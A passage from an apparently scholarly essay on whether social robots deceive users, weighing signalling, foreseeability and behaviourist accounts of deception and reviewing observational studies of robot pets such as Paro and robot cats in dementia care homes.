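- The sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

The receiver does not need to end up with a false belief. A large bet at poker may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it may raise enough doubt to make him fold. Requiring that the sender benefit rules out accidents, as requiring intention does in the traditional definition. If misleading signals benefit the sender, natural selection or some other mechanism will reinforce them, which explains why the sender keeps sending them.

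Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Fallis and Lewis accept the general view but think his test is too broad. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You find it empty, so the probability for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up. By Skyrms's test you have been misled, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

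Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure accuracy, and with three or more possible states, it is not always clear whether a signal that lowers the probability of the true state is misleading. With only two states, lowering the probability of the true state must raise the probability of the false one, so the signal is misleading on any measure.

### The averted eyes in numbers

The robot with the concealed camera is a two-state case, because either something is watching the woman or nothing is. Suppose that before the robot moves she gives each state a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that, in her experience, eyes point away from her on 95% of the occasions when their owner is not watching her, and on 5% of the occasions when their owner is. (These figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.) When the robot averts its eyes, Bayes' rule gives her new probability of being watched:

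(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.05

The camera is recording, so the true state is that something is watching her. The signal has misled her because it lowered the probability of that state from 0.5 to 0.05. It can do this without making her definitely believe that she is alone.

Whether the robot also deceived her depends on what the manufacturer gains. Suppose the company profits from the footage, and the woman would unplug the robot if she thought the chance of being watched was above 0.2. The averted eyes lowered her estimate from 0.5 to 0.05, so she leaves the robot on and the company keeps getting footage. This is deception because the continued footage gives the company a reason to keep the feature.

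If she were more relaxed and would unplug the robot only above 0.6, she would have left it on even if its eyes had never moved. Skyrms would still find a benefit, because he compares what the sender gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth, and in that case she would have unplugged the robot. Fallis and Lewis think this comparison makes it too easy to find a benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would have earned 12, so the sender may simply have blundered. The relaxed woman's case is less extreme. Averting the robot's eyes doesn't harm the company, but it gains the company nothing over keeping them still, so something else would have to explain why the robot looks away.

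Skyrms also required that the sender benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis drop this requirement because it would exclude white lies, and because the receiver's loss does not help explain why anyone sends the signal. The woman may therefore have been deceived even if the footage never harms her.

The 95% comes from her experience with people, but this model of robot might record all the time, wherever its eyes point. If she knew that, its averted eyes would give her no information about whether it was recording, so they could not mislead her. Fallis and Lewis accept a similar result for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* lure males of another genus, *Photinus*, by copying its mating signals, and then eat them. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the presence of these predators, a flash raises the probability that a mate is nearby and the probability that a predator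 is nearby in the same proportion, and rules out only the possibility that neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash no longer misleads, so the predator is sneaky but not deceptive. The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this to an executive's remark that a lie may not be a lie if everyone knows about it.

This is awkward for Sharkey and Sharkey, since similar reasoning would apply to the viceroy butterfly if birds' caution already reflects how many of the butterflies they meet are edible. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis give a different account of what a signal conveys, and under that account mimicry does mislead and deceive. So mimicry can still serve as an example of deception, but only if it is backed by a further theory.

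The philosopher Gregory McWhirter's rival account, in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), fairly well suits a robot that borrows a human cue. It considers the whole population in which the signals occur. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, deception arises when one sender benefits by using a signal differently from the average sender, while the receiver knows only the average. They reject this as a general definition, partly because it cannot count a signal as deceptive when every sender uses it the same way. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to functional theories in general, and Skyrms's in particular, because they classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

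To apply the signalling account, a researcher would have to find out how often averted eyes accompany each state, and in which population. In principle this would not require interviewing users, since Skyrms wanted a theory that would apply even to bacteria, which have no beliefs to report. But the result would apply only to users who had learned from those frequencies, and a child or a person with dementia may not have. The researcher would also need to know who gains from the signal, compared with what alternative, and whether the gain explains why the signal persists.

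With commercial robots, sales or usage figures might provide some of this evidence. If a company tried several designs and kept whichever held people's attention longest, it could end up with one that misleads people even though nobody intended it to. Fallis and Lewis concede that their concept may be "quite difficult to operationalize".

### A foreseeable effect

Another proposal counts an unintended false impression as deception only if the developers could have foreseen it. Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, argues that even developers who did not want to deceive anyone had the competence to foresee how people would respond to humanlike features and to correct any harmful consequences. For instance, some designers make robots clumsy or in need of help because people associate mistakes with humans and efficiency with machines. Research has also found that people tend to attribute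 a will of its own to a robot that cheats repeatedly, but to regard a robot that cheats once as faulty. A developer who knows of such findings has good reason to expect users to respond in the same way.

Andreas Matthias thinks that a machine necessarily deceives when it says "I love you", and he describes such deception as "foreseen but not intended". Sharkey and Sharkey go further and hold developers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen, whether or not they did. Their example is a robot pet that is made to entertain a child, but the child takes its actions as signs of "a genuine, alive pet". On this approach, the red-eyed cat would probably not be deceptive if its owner's reaction surprised the developers, but it might be if several people had said during testing that the cat looked angry.

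Foreseeability works better as a test of blame, which is how Sharkey and Sharkey use it, than as part of the definition of deception. Before anyone had noticed that people with dementia took dolls for babies, a manufacturer could plausibly say that nobody would have expected it. That was harder to say after James and colleagues published their findings in 2006. If the definition included foreseeability, the same doll could have become deceptive even though neither the doll nor what residents thought of it had changed. It is much less strange to say that the manufacturer, or the care home, acquired a new responsibility.

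To apply the test, a researcher would need to know what evidence, such as complaints, trial reports and published studies, was available when the developers made their decisions. The researcher would also need to know how common the misreading is, since developers can more easily foresee a mistake that a third of users make than one that a single user makes. Estimating how common it is requires evidence about users, and each new study adds to what later developers can foresee.

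## When an impression counts as a false belief

To count how many users misread a robot, researchers need a correct reading to compare with. The correct reading is easy to establish when a user thinks a robot cat is a living animal, because opening the battery compartment shows that she is wrong. It is much harder to establish when she thinks the cat is pleased to see her. She may also believe neither, and only talk as if she did.

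Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, lists three assumptions behind the complaint that emotional robots deceive people: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. The last two are about falsity, and one can hold without the other. For example, a robot that looks like a kitchen appliance and says it is a machine does not pretend to be an animal, but if it also says it is lonely, we still have to determine whether that is true.

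### Turkle's standard

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and older people respond to robots, thinks it is never true that a robot feels or loves. She allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) summarize her criticism that robots press people's "Darwinian buttons" by setting off the urge to nurture in children, or memories of old loves in older people. The children and older people then describe the bond as mutual, although the robot can give nothing back.

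Sharkey and Sharkey relied on a similar standard in 2011, when they called the illusion of mental life deceptive on the grounds that current robots have neither minds nor experiences. This standard simplifies a researcher's work because, if no robot feels anything, every user who believes a robot loves her is mistaken, and the researcher only has to find out what she believes.

Turkle's distinction between feeling and thinking is open to dispute. A simulated addition produces the right sum, so it is arguably addition, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Turkle in effect treats feelings like the storm. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks fear is whatever state results from danger and leads to flight would treat them like the addition. Turkle's "never" also covers every robot that anyone could build. A critic of today's robot cats doesn't need such a strong principle,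 since it is enough to know that stroking the cat triggers a programmed purr.

### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Danaher rejects Turkle's standard in favour of what he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, if a robot's outward behaviour is complete and consistent, that is sufficient ground for treating its apparent feelings as genuine for ethical purposes.

1. Nobody can observe another's inner states. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has only his behaviour to go by.
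2. Behaviour is therefore the main evidence anyone has about whether another's feelings are genuine.
3. No other evidence overrides behaviour that is complete and consistent.
4. When people are unsure whether they owe something to another being, they should err on the side of including it.
5. So if a robot's behaviour completely and consistently suggests a feeling, people may (and perhaps must) treat the feeling as genuine.
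6. A robot's expression of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

The third premise most needs defending, and Danaher considers two kinds of evidence that might override behaviour. The first is biological material. People take a dog's whimper seriously and dismiss a robot's, but if the robot consistently acts as though its whimper is genuine, he thinks the difference in treatment reflects only "an unjustifiable fealty to biology".

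The second is a brain. Requiring one made of neurons is the appeal to biology again, and if anything that works like a brain will do, a robot could have one. Danaher doubts that even this is necessary. He points to people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less like everyone else, and whose feelings nobody discounts after seeing the scan. He then imagines someone with no brain tissue at all who still acts like an ordinary adult. He concedes that such a person may be impossible, but thinks that if we met one we would find it hard to dismiss what they seemed to feel.

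Completeness concerns how many kinds of behaviour support the inference, and consistency concerns whether they agree. The painted eyes fail the completeness test because nothing else in the robot's behaviour suggests that it can see. A care assistant could discover this as well as an engineer could, by watching the robot for longer. But Danaher sets no threshold for how complete the behaviour must be, and a robot that seems fond of its owner for ten minutes may not seem so over a month.

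A more basic difficulty is that the conclusion concerns what people have good reason to believe, which is not always true. Danaher explicitly takes no position on what mental states ultimately are. Suppose a robot passes every behavioural test but feels nothing. Its owner believes that it has feelings, which is reasonable according to ethical behaviourism, but she is wrong because the robot's signals misled her. On Danaher's own first-pass definition, the robot has deceived her. Danaher could reply that nobody could ever show that she was mistaken, since behaviour is the best evidence there is.

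That reply depends on the third premise, which is open to an objection unrelated to biology. A dog's whimper is evidence of pain because pain is the best explanation of it. When designers have copied a whimper to make owners respond, the copying explains the sound just as well, so the sound is poor evidence of anything else. Likewise, a parrot's saying "I'm sad" is poor evidence of sadness if its owner taught it the phrase, although the parrot is as biological as the dog. Danaher could answer that the parrot's behaviour is too limited to pass his tests. But designers can copy as much behaviour as they like, and the more deliberately they copy it, the weaker the evidence its completeness provides. The case of people with hydrocephalus doesn't answer this objection, because nobody designed them to seem to have feelings.

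*Knowledge Isn't Power* raises a practical objection to Danaher's view. It interprets Danaher as treating superficial state deception as the lesser problem because someone who overestimates a robot will at worst be too cautious, as she would be if she thought its blind eyes were watching her. But people who overestimate a robot may also trust it too much. A patient who thinks a robot cares about her might take its advice when she should have called a nurse.

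Claims about abilities are easier to judge than claims about feelings. *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* counts a robot as deceptive if it signals that people can converse with it as they would with a human when they can't. Anyone can test this by talking to the robot. Better software could make such conversation possible without changing Turkle's verdict on whether the robot feels anything.

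Some user beliefs are false however these disputes are resolved. A person with dementia who thinks that Paro, a robot seal, is a living animal is mistaken even if, as Danaher argues, a robot's affection may be genuine. Turkle and Danaher disagree about whether her belief is false only when she knows that Paro is a machine and believes that it likes her.

### Emotional cues without beliefs

Damiano and Dumouchel think that both the critics and the users' defenders look for beliefs where there need not be any. If a friend lends you a jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental", he is recommending care, not claiming that it has moods. Similarly, a driver who says that her car broke down on purpose is responding to a tool that is no longer dependable, not describing its intentions. She now has to deal with the car as something that acts, and other people are her most familiar model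 for that.

Damiano and Dumouchel take the same approach to emotional expression. On the view they attribute to Descartes, an emotion is internal, its expression is external, and the expression is genuine if the two match. By that standard a robot's smile has to be fake. They argue instead that expressions of emotion are part of how two parties coordinate. One party's smile alters the other's mood and readiness to act, which affects the first in turn, and there is no separate inner fact that the smile has to match. Roboticists already build robots on this principle, which they call the affective loop. The robot expresses something, the user reacts, and the robot responds to the reaction. Damiano and Dumouchel therefore say that the user's reaction does not require any false belief.

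But saying that treating something as an agent does not require beliefs about its mental states is weaker than saying it does not produce them. They concede that it will in many cases lead people to form such beliefs, which may or may not be true. How often this happens with robots is a question for research, and we cannot use the argument to clear any particular robot of deception. The jigsaw's owner is also an easy case, since he has used it for years and nobody designed it to seem moody.

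Treating emotional expressions only as coordination has a more serious problem. Someone who marries for money and fakes tenderness for twenty years may coordinate very well with their spouse. That would not console a spouse who found out, because they had taken the tenderness as a sign of real affection. If people interpret a robot's tenderness this way, they can be similarly mistaken. Danaher also does not follow Damiano and Dumouchel on this point, because he thinks a claim about a robot's feelings can be correct or incorrect, not just useful.

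### Belief, pretence and appearance

Still, they are right that a person can treat a robot as if it had feelings without believing that it does. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, likewise argues that anthropomorphism is grounded in interaction and independent of what people believe about the thing they are interacting with. Adults sometimes anthropomorphize things they know have no mind. People can do this in several distinct ways, none of which is the same as believing that the thing has a mind.

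Someone who believes that a robot cat is hungry takes its hunger as a fact and connects it with her other beliefs, so she expects the cat to eat and worries if it doesn't. Someone who is pretending acts as if the cat were hungry while knowing that it isn't. In the same way, a child who pours invisible tea for a doll would be astonished to see the doll drink it.

Suspension of disbelief is more passive, since a theatre audience doesn't act anything out. Audience members can still use what they know about the actors, so they don't try to help when Hamlet dies on stage.

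The last possibility is an appearance that persists after a person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Measuring the lines does not make them look equal. The viewer cannot help seeing them as unequal, yet she isn't wrong about their length and would bet that they are the same. A robot cat might look contented to someone in the same way. Another example may be films of moving triangles and circles, in which viewers readily describe the shapes as chasing or wanting things.

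If deception requires a false belief, only the first of these people can be deceived about the cat's hunger. A definition that requires only a misleading "impression" might also include the person for whom the appearance persists, though it would be odd to call her misled when she can say exactly what is wrong with that appearance. Wang and colleagues' proposal about fast and slow thinking is partly meant to address such cases.

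### Stage magic

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares social robots with stage magic, starting from a 1993 paper by the software designer Bruce Tognazzini. Tognazzini distinguished the magician's reality of sleight of hand and rigged apparatus from the spectators' reality, in which the laws of nature fail. He thought the illusion was honest as long as magicians did not claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. By the same reasoning, a designer may give a machine a warm personality if its users know that the warmth belongs to a character.

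Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but objects to the idea of two realities, one true and one false, which he traces to Plato. He prefers to speak of a single performance by the designer, the user and the robot. The user helps make up the story by talking to the robot and stroking it. While the performance succeeds, what she experiences is emotion, not the appearance of emotion. It fails when someone, possibly the same user the next day, says that the emotions are not real. Coeckelbergh would have us ask whether the performance is good for the people involved, which he thinks we can do without settling what is real.

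This is a good description of what it is like to be absorbed in something. One of his examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt for imaginary creatures in real streets. Players experience the walk and the hunt as a single activity, not as a real walk and an illusory hunt. But if you ask a player whether there is really a creature on the pavement, she will say no. She can have this experience and still hold accurate beliefs, so describing the experience does not settle what she believes.

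Coeckelbergh also grants that a failed performance need not be a problem if everyone knew it was a show, but is one if somebody claimed that the machine has emotions. That claim seems objectionable only if it is false or unsupported, which brings back the distinction he wanted to avoid. His comparison also works best for people who know they are watching a show. He argues that users share responsibility for the performance because they help to create it. That is reasonable for someone who buys a companion robot, but much less so for a care-home resident who may not realize that anyone is performing.

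### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain how someone can know that a robot is a machine and still chat to it. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, as they would a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. Any depiction involves three "scenes", which people map onto one another part by part. With Michelangelo's *David*, these are the piece of marble, the marble seen as the figure of a man, and the biblical warrior about to fight Goliath. With a robot, they are the raw machinery, the features of the machinery that depict the character, and the character that the user imagines. The user then pretends to interact with that character, using the depiction as a guide.

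The paper's main example is a recorded encounter between three Danish adults and Smooth, an English-speaking robot that serves drinks. The woman, called Beth in the paper, took a glass of water. When Smooth said "Cheers!", she lifted her glass slightly and said "Cheers" back. Then she laughed and spoke to her companions in Danish. One of them had walked around the robot to see what it was carrying, and the other stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye.

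Clark and Fischer point out three things. Beth was willing to play along and the two men were not. She ignored the fact that Smooth had no arms and could not have raised a glass. And she switched from addressing the character to talking in front of the machine, in a way that would have been very rude if Smooth had been a person. The switch is useful as evidence about users because an observer can see it. It isn't conclusive, since people sometimes talk in front of a waiter in a language he doesn't speak. But someone who believes that a robot has feelings should find it harder to stop addressing it in mid-conversation than someone who is pretending.

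According to Clark and Fischer, a depiction also needs an interpretive framework. A drawn circle might be a bicycle wheel, an earring or the path of the earth around the sun, and whoever drew it has to let the viewer know which. A therapist who says only "this is Paro" provides very little framework. A patient could then stroke Paro without taking it as a depiction, just as someone might wave at a shop-window mannequin before noticing what it was. Clark and Fischer's puzzle starts from the observation that people know robots are artifacts, and their solution does not apply to people who don't know this.

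Their account also allows for mistakes by people who recognise that a robot's friendliness is a performance. Beth could have understood that Smooth's sociability was a performance and still have been wrong about whether it was filming her. Her understanding would have protected her from superficial state deception, but not from hidden state deception, which concerns the robot's machinery.

The proposal appeared with replies from researchers in several disciplines, and Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls it controversial. Some critics replied that, outside journal articles, people treat robots as actual social agents. Others thought people put robots in a category of their own. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, argues that robots merge the character with the prop, which can confuse people. The confusion is understandable,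 because Smooth plays a waiter and also delivers the water, which an actor in that role wouldn't do.

Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may be unable to tell whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, in which case their reports about it will be incomplete or inaccurate. Asking people would then be unreliable, even though it is the most obvious way to find out whether Clark and Fischer are right about a given person. Their account could still be true.

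### Whether attributing a feeling commits anyone to its reality

Researchers often say that people attribute mental states to robots without committing themselves to the reality of those states. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri argued in 2025 that it is unclear how this could happen. He asks what it takes for someone, say John, to attribute a belief to a robot. It can't consist in saying "the robot believes this is an apple", because John can attribute the belief silently, and he can say the words without meaning them. Running away from the robot, or any other behaviour, fails for similar reasons. The simplest remaining answer is that John believes the robot has the belief, but then he is committed to the reality of that belief. Datteri points out that although people can speak figuratively, it makes little sense to say that someone believes something figuratively.

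This follows only if attribution is a kind of belief, and Datteri accepts that others might define it differently. Many researchers use "attribution" more loosely, for describing or treating a robot as if it had mental states, whatever one believes. The looser usage does no harm as long as nobody reads a belief into it. What survives any choice of definition is that a remark such as "the cat wants her dinner" could express quite different beliefs. Adapted to the cat, the stances that Datteri distinguishes are:

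- Realism: the speaker believes that the cat wants her dinner.
- Eliminativism: the speaker believes that the cat does not want anything, and says it for some other reason, perhaps to amuse a grandchild.
- Reductionism: the speaker believes that the cat is in some non-mental state that makes the remark apt, such as having a low battery.
- Fictionalism: the speaker believes that the cat wants her dinner in a story that they are making up.
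- Agnosticism: the speaker has no belief either way.

He treats instrumentalism separately because it involves a decision rather than a belief. To predict what the cat will do, an instrumentalist assumes that it wants things, much as one might accept a premise for the sake of argument. The stances can also combine, since someone making up a story about the cat will normally be an eliminativist as well.

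Agnosticism is easy to overlook. In Datteri's sense, it means having no belief on the matter at all, which is different from saying "I don't know", since a person might say that while having a definite belief. Datteri suspects that agnosticism is rare, at least among people watching films of animated shapes. But Damiano and Dumouchel cite research in which children, adults and older people placed social robots between the usual categories, as "sort of alive" or "alive enough". If a user thinks this, a researcher who makes the user choose between "alive" and "not alive" will record a belief that the user didn't have.

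Persistent appearances don't fit easily into the list. Datteri discusses a man who hallucinates a dog in his living room, accepts his doctor's word that there is no dog, and in some sense goes on believing in it. If that is right, a woman who knows the robot cat isn't hungry, but to whom it still looks hungry, might have a false belief that she refuses to act on. The comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests otherwise, since someone who has measured the lines and would bet on the result no longer believes they differ. Whether the woman has a false belief may depend on whether the appearance still affects what she does when she isn't thinking about it.

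### What knowing better protects against

*Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that telling users what a robot is does not give them control over how they respond, because social cues set off reactions that may be rooted in biology. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but it cites experiments. In one, a robot pressed people to continue with a menial task after they had learned that they could stop at any time. Almost half obeyed, though they protested repeatedly and many of them thought the robot was broken or mistaken. In another, a robot that adapted its script to the cultural background of passers-by got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

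These people probably knew the robot was a machine. Some of those who obeyed even gave this as a reason, saying that robots could not respond to anything new, so presumably they saw no point in arguing. Knowing this did not protect them from the robot's influence, and may have made some of them more compliant. But their obedience does not show that they had a misleading impression of the robot, so it would be a mistake in this case to treat its influence on them as evidence of deception.

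The paper is rather quick to infer from a robot's influence on people that they are unaware of what it is. It accepts that people do not simply regard robots as living things, but says that they are not aware "on all conscious and unconscious levels" that they are dealing with a machine. Its own comparison with films counts against this inference. People become attached to film characters while knowing that the characters do not exist, and nobody concludes from their tears that they are unaware of watching a film.

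Strong attachment is just as hard to interpret. When Replika's makers removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations in 2023, users were so upset that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users. Few of them can have thought Replika was human. Some may have thought it loved them, while others may have missed something they knew to be a program, and their distress would look much the same either way.

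Knowledge therefore does more to prevent false beliefs than to stop users from responding to the impression. A user who really understands that a robot cat cannot be hungry does not have a false belief about its hunger, but the meowing may still bother her, and she may spend her evening trying to soothe it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* recommends that designers make a robot's nature as transparent as they can, while accepting that this will not remove the false impression. Even if the impression remains, transparency might help the user recognize it as an appearance instead of believing it.

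### The resident and the robot cat

These distinctions suggest what to look for in the care-home resident who fed her robot cat. Giving it a spoonful of food fits almost any of the readings below, but each leads us to expect different behavior from her during the rest of the day. The entries are reasonable guesses, not established signs.

| Reading | What else she might say | What else she might do | Is a belief of hers false? |
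|---|---|---|---|
| She believes it is a living cat | Asks who feeds it at night, or whether it is ill | Worries when it does not swallow, puts down water, tries to let it out | Yes, by any standard |
| She believes it is a machine that feels hunger | "I know he's a robot, but he gets hungry" | Accepts new batteries calmly, but objects to leaving it alone or switching it off | Yes for Turkle; for Danaher, it depends on the cat's other behaviour |
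| She is pretending | Uses a special voice for the cat and her ordinary voice for staff | Is content with an empty spoon, and stops when her own tea arrives | No |
| She is suspending disbelief | Says that it is a toy if someone asks, and may resent the question | Is absorbed while it moves and purrs, and makes no plans for its next meal | No |
| It looks hungry to her although she knows better | "It does sound hungry, doesn't it?" | Reaches out at each meow, then checks herself | No, unless the appearance counts as a belief |
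| She has no settled view | Gives different answers at different times, or says it is "sort of alive" | Shows no surprise at either the purring or the batteries | Perhaps not |

The user's reaction when the robot cat fails to eat is probably the most revealing evidence. The uneaten food would worry her if she believed the cat was alive, but she would expect it if she were playing a game. Her use of real food is some evidence against pretence, because an empty spoon would have been enough for a game and purée makes a mess of the fur. It doesn't rule pretence out, since children also push real food at their dolls.

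Dementia makes several of these signs less reliable. A resident who thinks the cat is alive may never ask about its next meal because she has forgotten the last one, and so look as if she is suspending disbelief. One who is pretending may have trouble switching back to her ordinary voice. A resident's belief may also change during a visit, if she takes the cat for a real one when it stirs and recognizes it as a toy when she feels the hard body under the fur. An observer would then have to record what she said and did in order, because a summary would mix the two beliefs together. Asking her directly whether the cat is real might settle the matter, or it might give her an idea she did not have before.

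The enjoyment the caregiver recalled fits every row of the table. The account does not include what she said to the cat or what she did when the food stayed on its mouth.

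## What observation in dementia care shows

Scenes like the one with the spoonful of purée appear throughout the research on robots in dementia care. Wang and colleagues started their review with 991 records and kept 26 studies, in which 558 people with dementia met 21 robots. Twelve of the robots resembled animals or other creatures, eight resembled people, and one, the toy robot Cozmo, resembled neither. In most of the studies, people interacted freely with the robot while someone observed them, typically over four to twelve weeks.

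Wang and colleagues sorted the robots' design cues into four groups. The first imitates signs of life, such as a simulated heartbeat, blinking, or the slight sway that makes the humanoid robot NAO seem to breathe when it isn't talking. The second suggests social intentions, as when a robot cat rolls onto its back to invite a tickle. The third makes a robot resemble a familiar being through its shape, movement, and sounds such as barking or crying. The fourth, which includes hard plastic and clumsy dancing, reveals that the robot is a machine. They think the fourth group might break an illusion and the other three might contribute to one, but they found too little evidence to say which cues do.

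### Six patterns of response

They also looked for recurring patterns in how people with dementia responded to the robots, and found six:

- People attributed biological traits to the robot. When the humanoid robot Pepper was in sleep mode, a resident remarked, "He is so saggy, isn't he?"
- They gave it a gender or an age. Someone guessed that Pepper "must be eleven or twelve years old".
- They credited it with thoughts and feelings. After Paro cooed and looked at him, a hospital patient called Max concluded, "Yes, you like me," and held up his palm for a high five.
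- They gave it a social role. One woman treated Telenoid as her student and took books from the shelf to discuss with it.
- They worried about it and looked after it. Some asked about feeding a robot cat, and a woman seemed to check the diaper of Hiro, the robot baby, when it cried.
- They wavered about what it was, like the person who called Paro a friendly little seal and then observed, "There are his batteries."

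Only the last pattern is directly about what people thought the robot was. The others are about how people talked to it or treated it, and people can talk affectionately to a robot whatever they believe. One person said of a robot cat, "The poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" Wang and colleagues count this as empathy, and it may well be, but the speaker did not think the cat was alive.

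The woman with the books presents a different problem, because her behaviour is poor evidence that the robot gave her a false impression of having a mind. Telenoid only relays the words of a person in another room, and the researchers had explained this to her with a picture beforehand and again just before the session. She may have forgotten the explanation or understood it, but in either case she was discussing literature with a person who was listening.

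### Second-hand reports

Most of the responses in the review were reported by someone other than the user. For instance, it was a staff member who thought the woman was checking Hiro's diaper. The researchers published that interpretation, and Wang and colleagues classified it as caretaking. It is a reasonable guess, but nobody recorded the woman saying anything about a diaper.

In another report, a man saw a robot cat meow or roll onto its back, and the researchers wrote that he thought it was in pain or needed help. They had more evidence this time, because he asked the cat what was wrong and tried to help it sit up again. His questions and actions were consistent with each other and with the belief the researchers attributed to him. He could also have been playing at looking after a cat, though it would be odd to pretend the cat was in distress when it rolled over, since that movement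 was meant to look playful.

Several of the studies reported that people with severe dementia took the robots for real people or animals, while people with mild dementia saw them as toys or machines. This difference is plausible, but people with severe dementia are also less able to say what they think, so observers have to infer more from their behavior. A person who cannot say "it's only a toy" may look more deceived than she is. Data on this group are also scarce, since only 16 of the 26 studies reported how severe people's dementia was, and about 13% of the people in those 16 studies had severe dementia. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers combine observation with methods that let people with dementia speak for themselves.

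### What staff say about the robot

A resident's idea of a robot may also come from the person who hands it to her. Only seven of the 26 studies described how anyone introduced the robot. In four, staff or researchers said it was a robot, in one they treated it like a human baby, and Wang and colleagues class the other two as neutral. In the remaining 19 studies, a reader can't tell whether a resident who treated a robot dog as a puppy came up with that idea herself.

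Thirteen studies reported how staff, relatives or researchers talked about the robot during the sessions. Wang and colleagues counted five in which these people sustained the illusion. That count is probably too low, because it leaves out three more studies in which someone motivated a resident by presenting the robot as a living thing. They asked the resident to "keep an eye on" the puppy, told her that the cat was waiting for her to get up, or asked her to look after a baby.

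Sorting whole studies into honest and dishonest ones would not help much either, because in three of the five, including Max's, people also explained what the robot was. Staff had told Max about the sensors in Paro's whiskers, but they also said that Paro seemed to like him and was looking right at him. When Max said that Paro liked him, he may have been interpreting its coo or agreeing with the staff.

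None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards what the robot was. Wang and colleagues raise this as an ethical issue, but they also worry that a debriefing could distress someone attached to the robot. Without one, researchers also lose evidence of what residents believed, because a resident's surprise, or lack of it, on learning that the cat has a motor would probably show whether they already knew.

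Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, in *Robot Dilemmas*, describe how care staff handle the question of telling residents that robot cats and dogs are robots. They interviewed 93 staff at 13 Swedish nursing homes, and robots came up in about two-thirds of the interviews. They also observed care at eight homes. Swedish guidelines strictly require truthfulness about what a robot can do, but only a few care workers said they always explained that the animals were robots. One who thought this important admitted to saying "Look at the beautiful cat!" and petting it like a real one before telling the resident what it was. Residents with poor short-term memory forget the explanation, so staff might have to repeat it several times a day. An assistant nurse called this "cruel" and compared it to sitting in the cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects.

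Many staff therefore stayed vague, and some lied. When one resident's robot dog got dirty or broke down, staff quietly swapped it for an identical one. In another home, staff had learned to toss robot cats gently into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to seek them out. One assistant nurse described asking residents, "Have you fed it today then?", and said they might reply that he had eaten loads.

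Wang and colleagues treat questions about feeding as a sign that people see the robot as a creature in need of care. But in the Swedish homes, staff sometimes brought up feeding first, and both staff and relatives brought food, bowls and leashes for the robots. An observer who sees a bowl of cat food beside the bed can infer little about the resident's beliefs without knowing who put it there.

Observers can fall into this too. When a resident talked fondly about her pet, Redmalm and colleagues answered supportively, and only afterwards realized that they had helped to make the robot seem alive. They had no obvious alternative. Correcting her would have changed what they had come to observe, and she might well have taken silence for agreement.

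The clearest false belief in their paper involved a robot cat that a member of staff handed to a resident as if it were alive. The resident stroked it for a while, remarked that its ears felt rather like plastic, and suggested taking it to a vet. After looking more closely, the resident realized the cat wasn't real, became upset and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The suggestion about the vet fits a belief that the cat was real, and the resident would have had no reason to be angry if they had only been playing. But the assistant nurse who told the researchers about it had only heard the story from a colleague. Even if every detail is right, the staff member who presented the cat as alive also contributed to the mistake, and the resident did not blame the robot.

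Persson, Thunman and colleagues follow such an understanding as it develops in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*. The paper has the same four authors as *Robot Dilemmas*, so the two are not independent evidence, but it reports conversations line by line. It draws on about 100 hours spent in five Swedish care homes and about 200 minutes of video.

In one of these conversations, a care worker called Flora shows a robot cat to a resident, Elisabeth, without saying what it is. Elisabeth asks, "Is it alive?" Flora doesn't tell her. Elisabeth strokes the cat and asks whether it pees indoors, and Flora assures her that he does not. When Elisabeth asks the cat if it is hungry, Flora says that he doesn't eat. Soon Elisabeth is imitating the cat's purr and marvelling at how it stretches.

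Everything Flora says is true of a robot, but "he" suggests an animal, and "he does not pee inside" suggests a well-trained one. The transcript doesn't show whether Elisabeth ended up believing that the cat was alive. If she did, its stretching and Flora's choice of words probably both contributed, but the transcript doesn't show how much each did. Elisabeth began by asking what a researcher would want to know, and nobody told her the answer.

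How willing staff are to play along may depend on local ideas of good care, and most of the studies in the review took place in Europe. In *Following Their Realities*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examine caregivers' views of robotic deception in what they call a Confucian country. Care workers in the Swedish homes also spoke of "following" residents, and three agreed that this was not tricking anyone, because it was the residents' reality and not their own. Whether or not that is a good defence, people who follow a resident's reality also help create it.

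### A robot cat for washing floors

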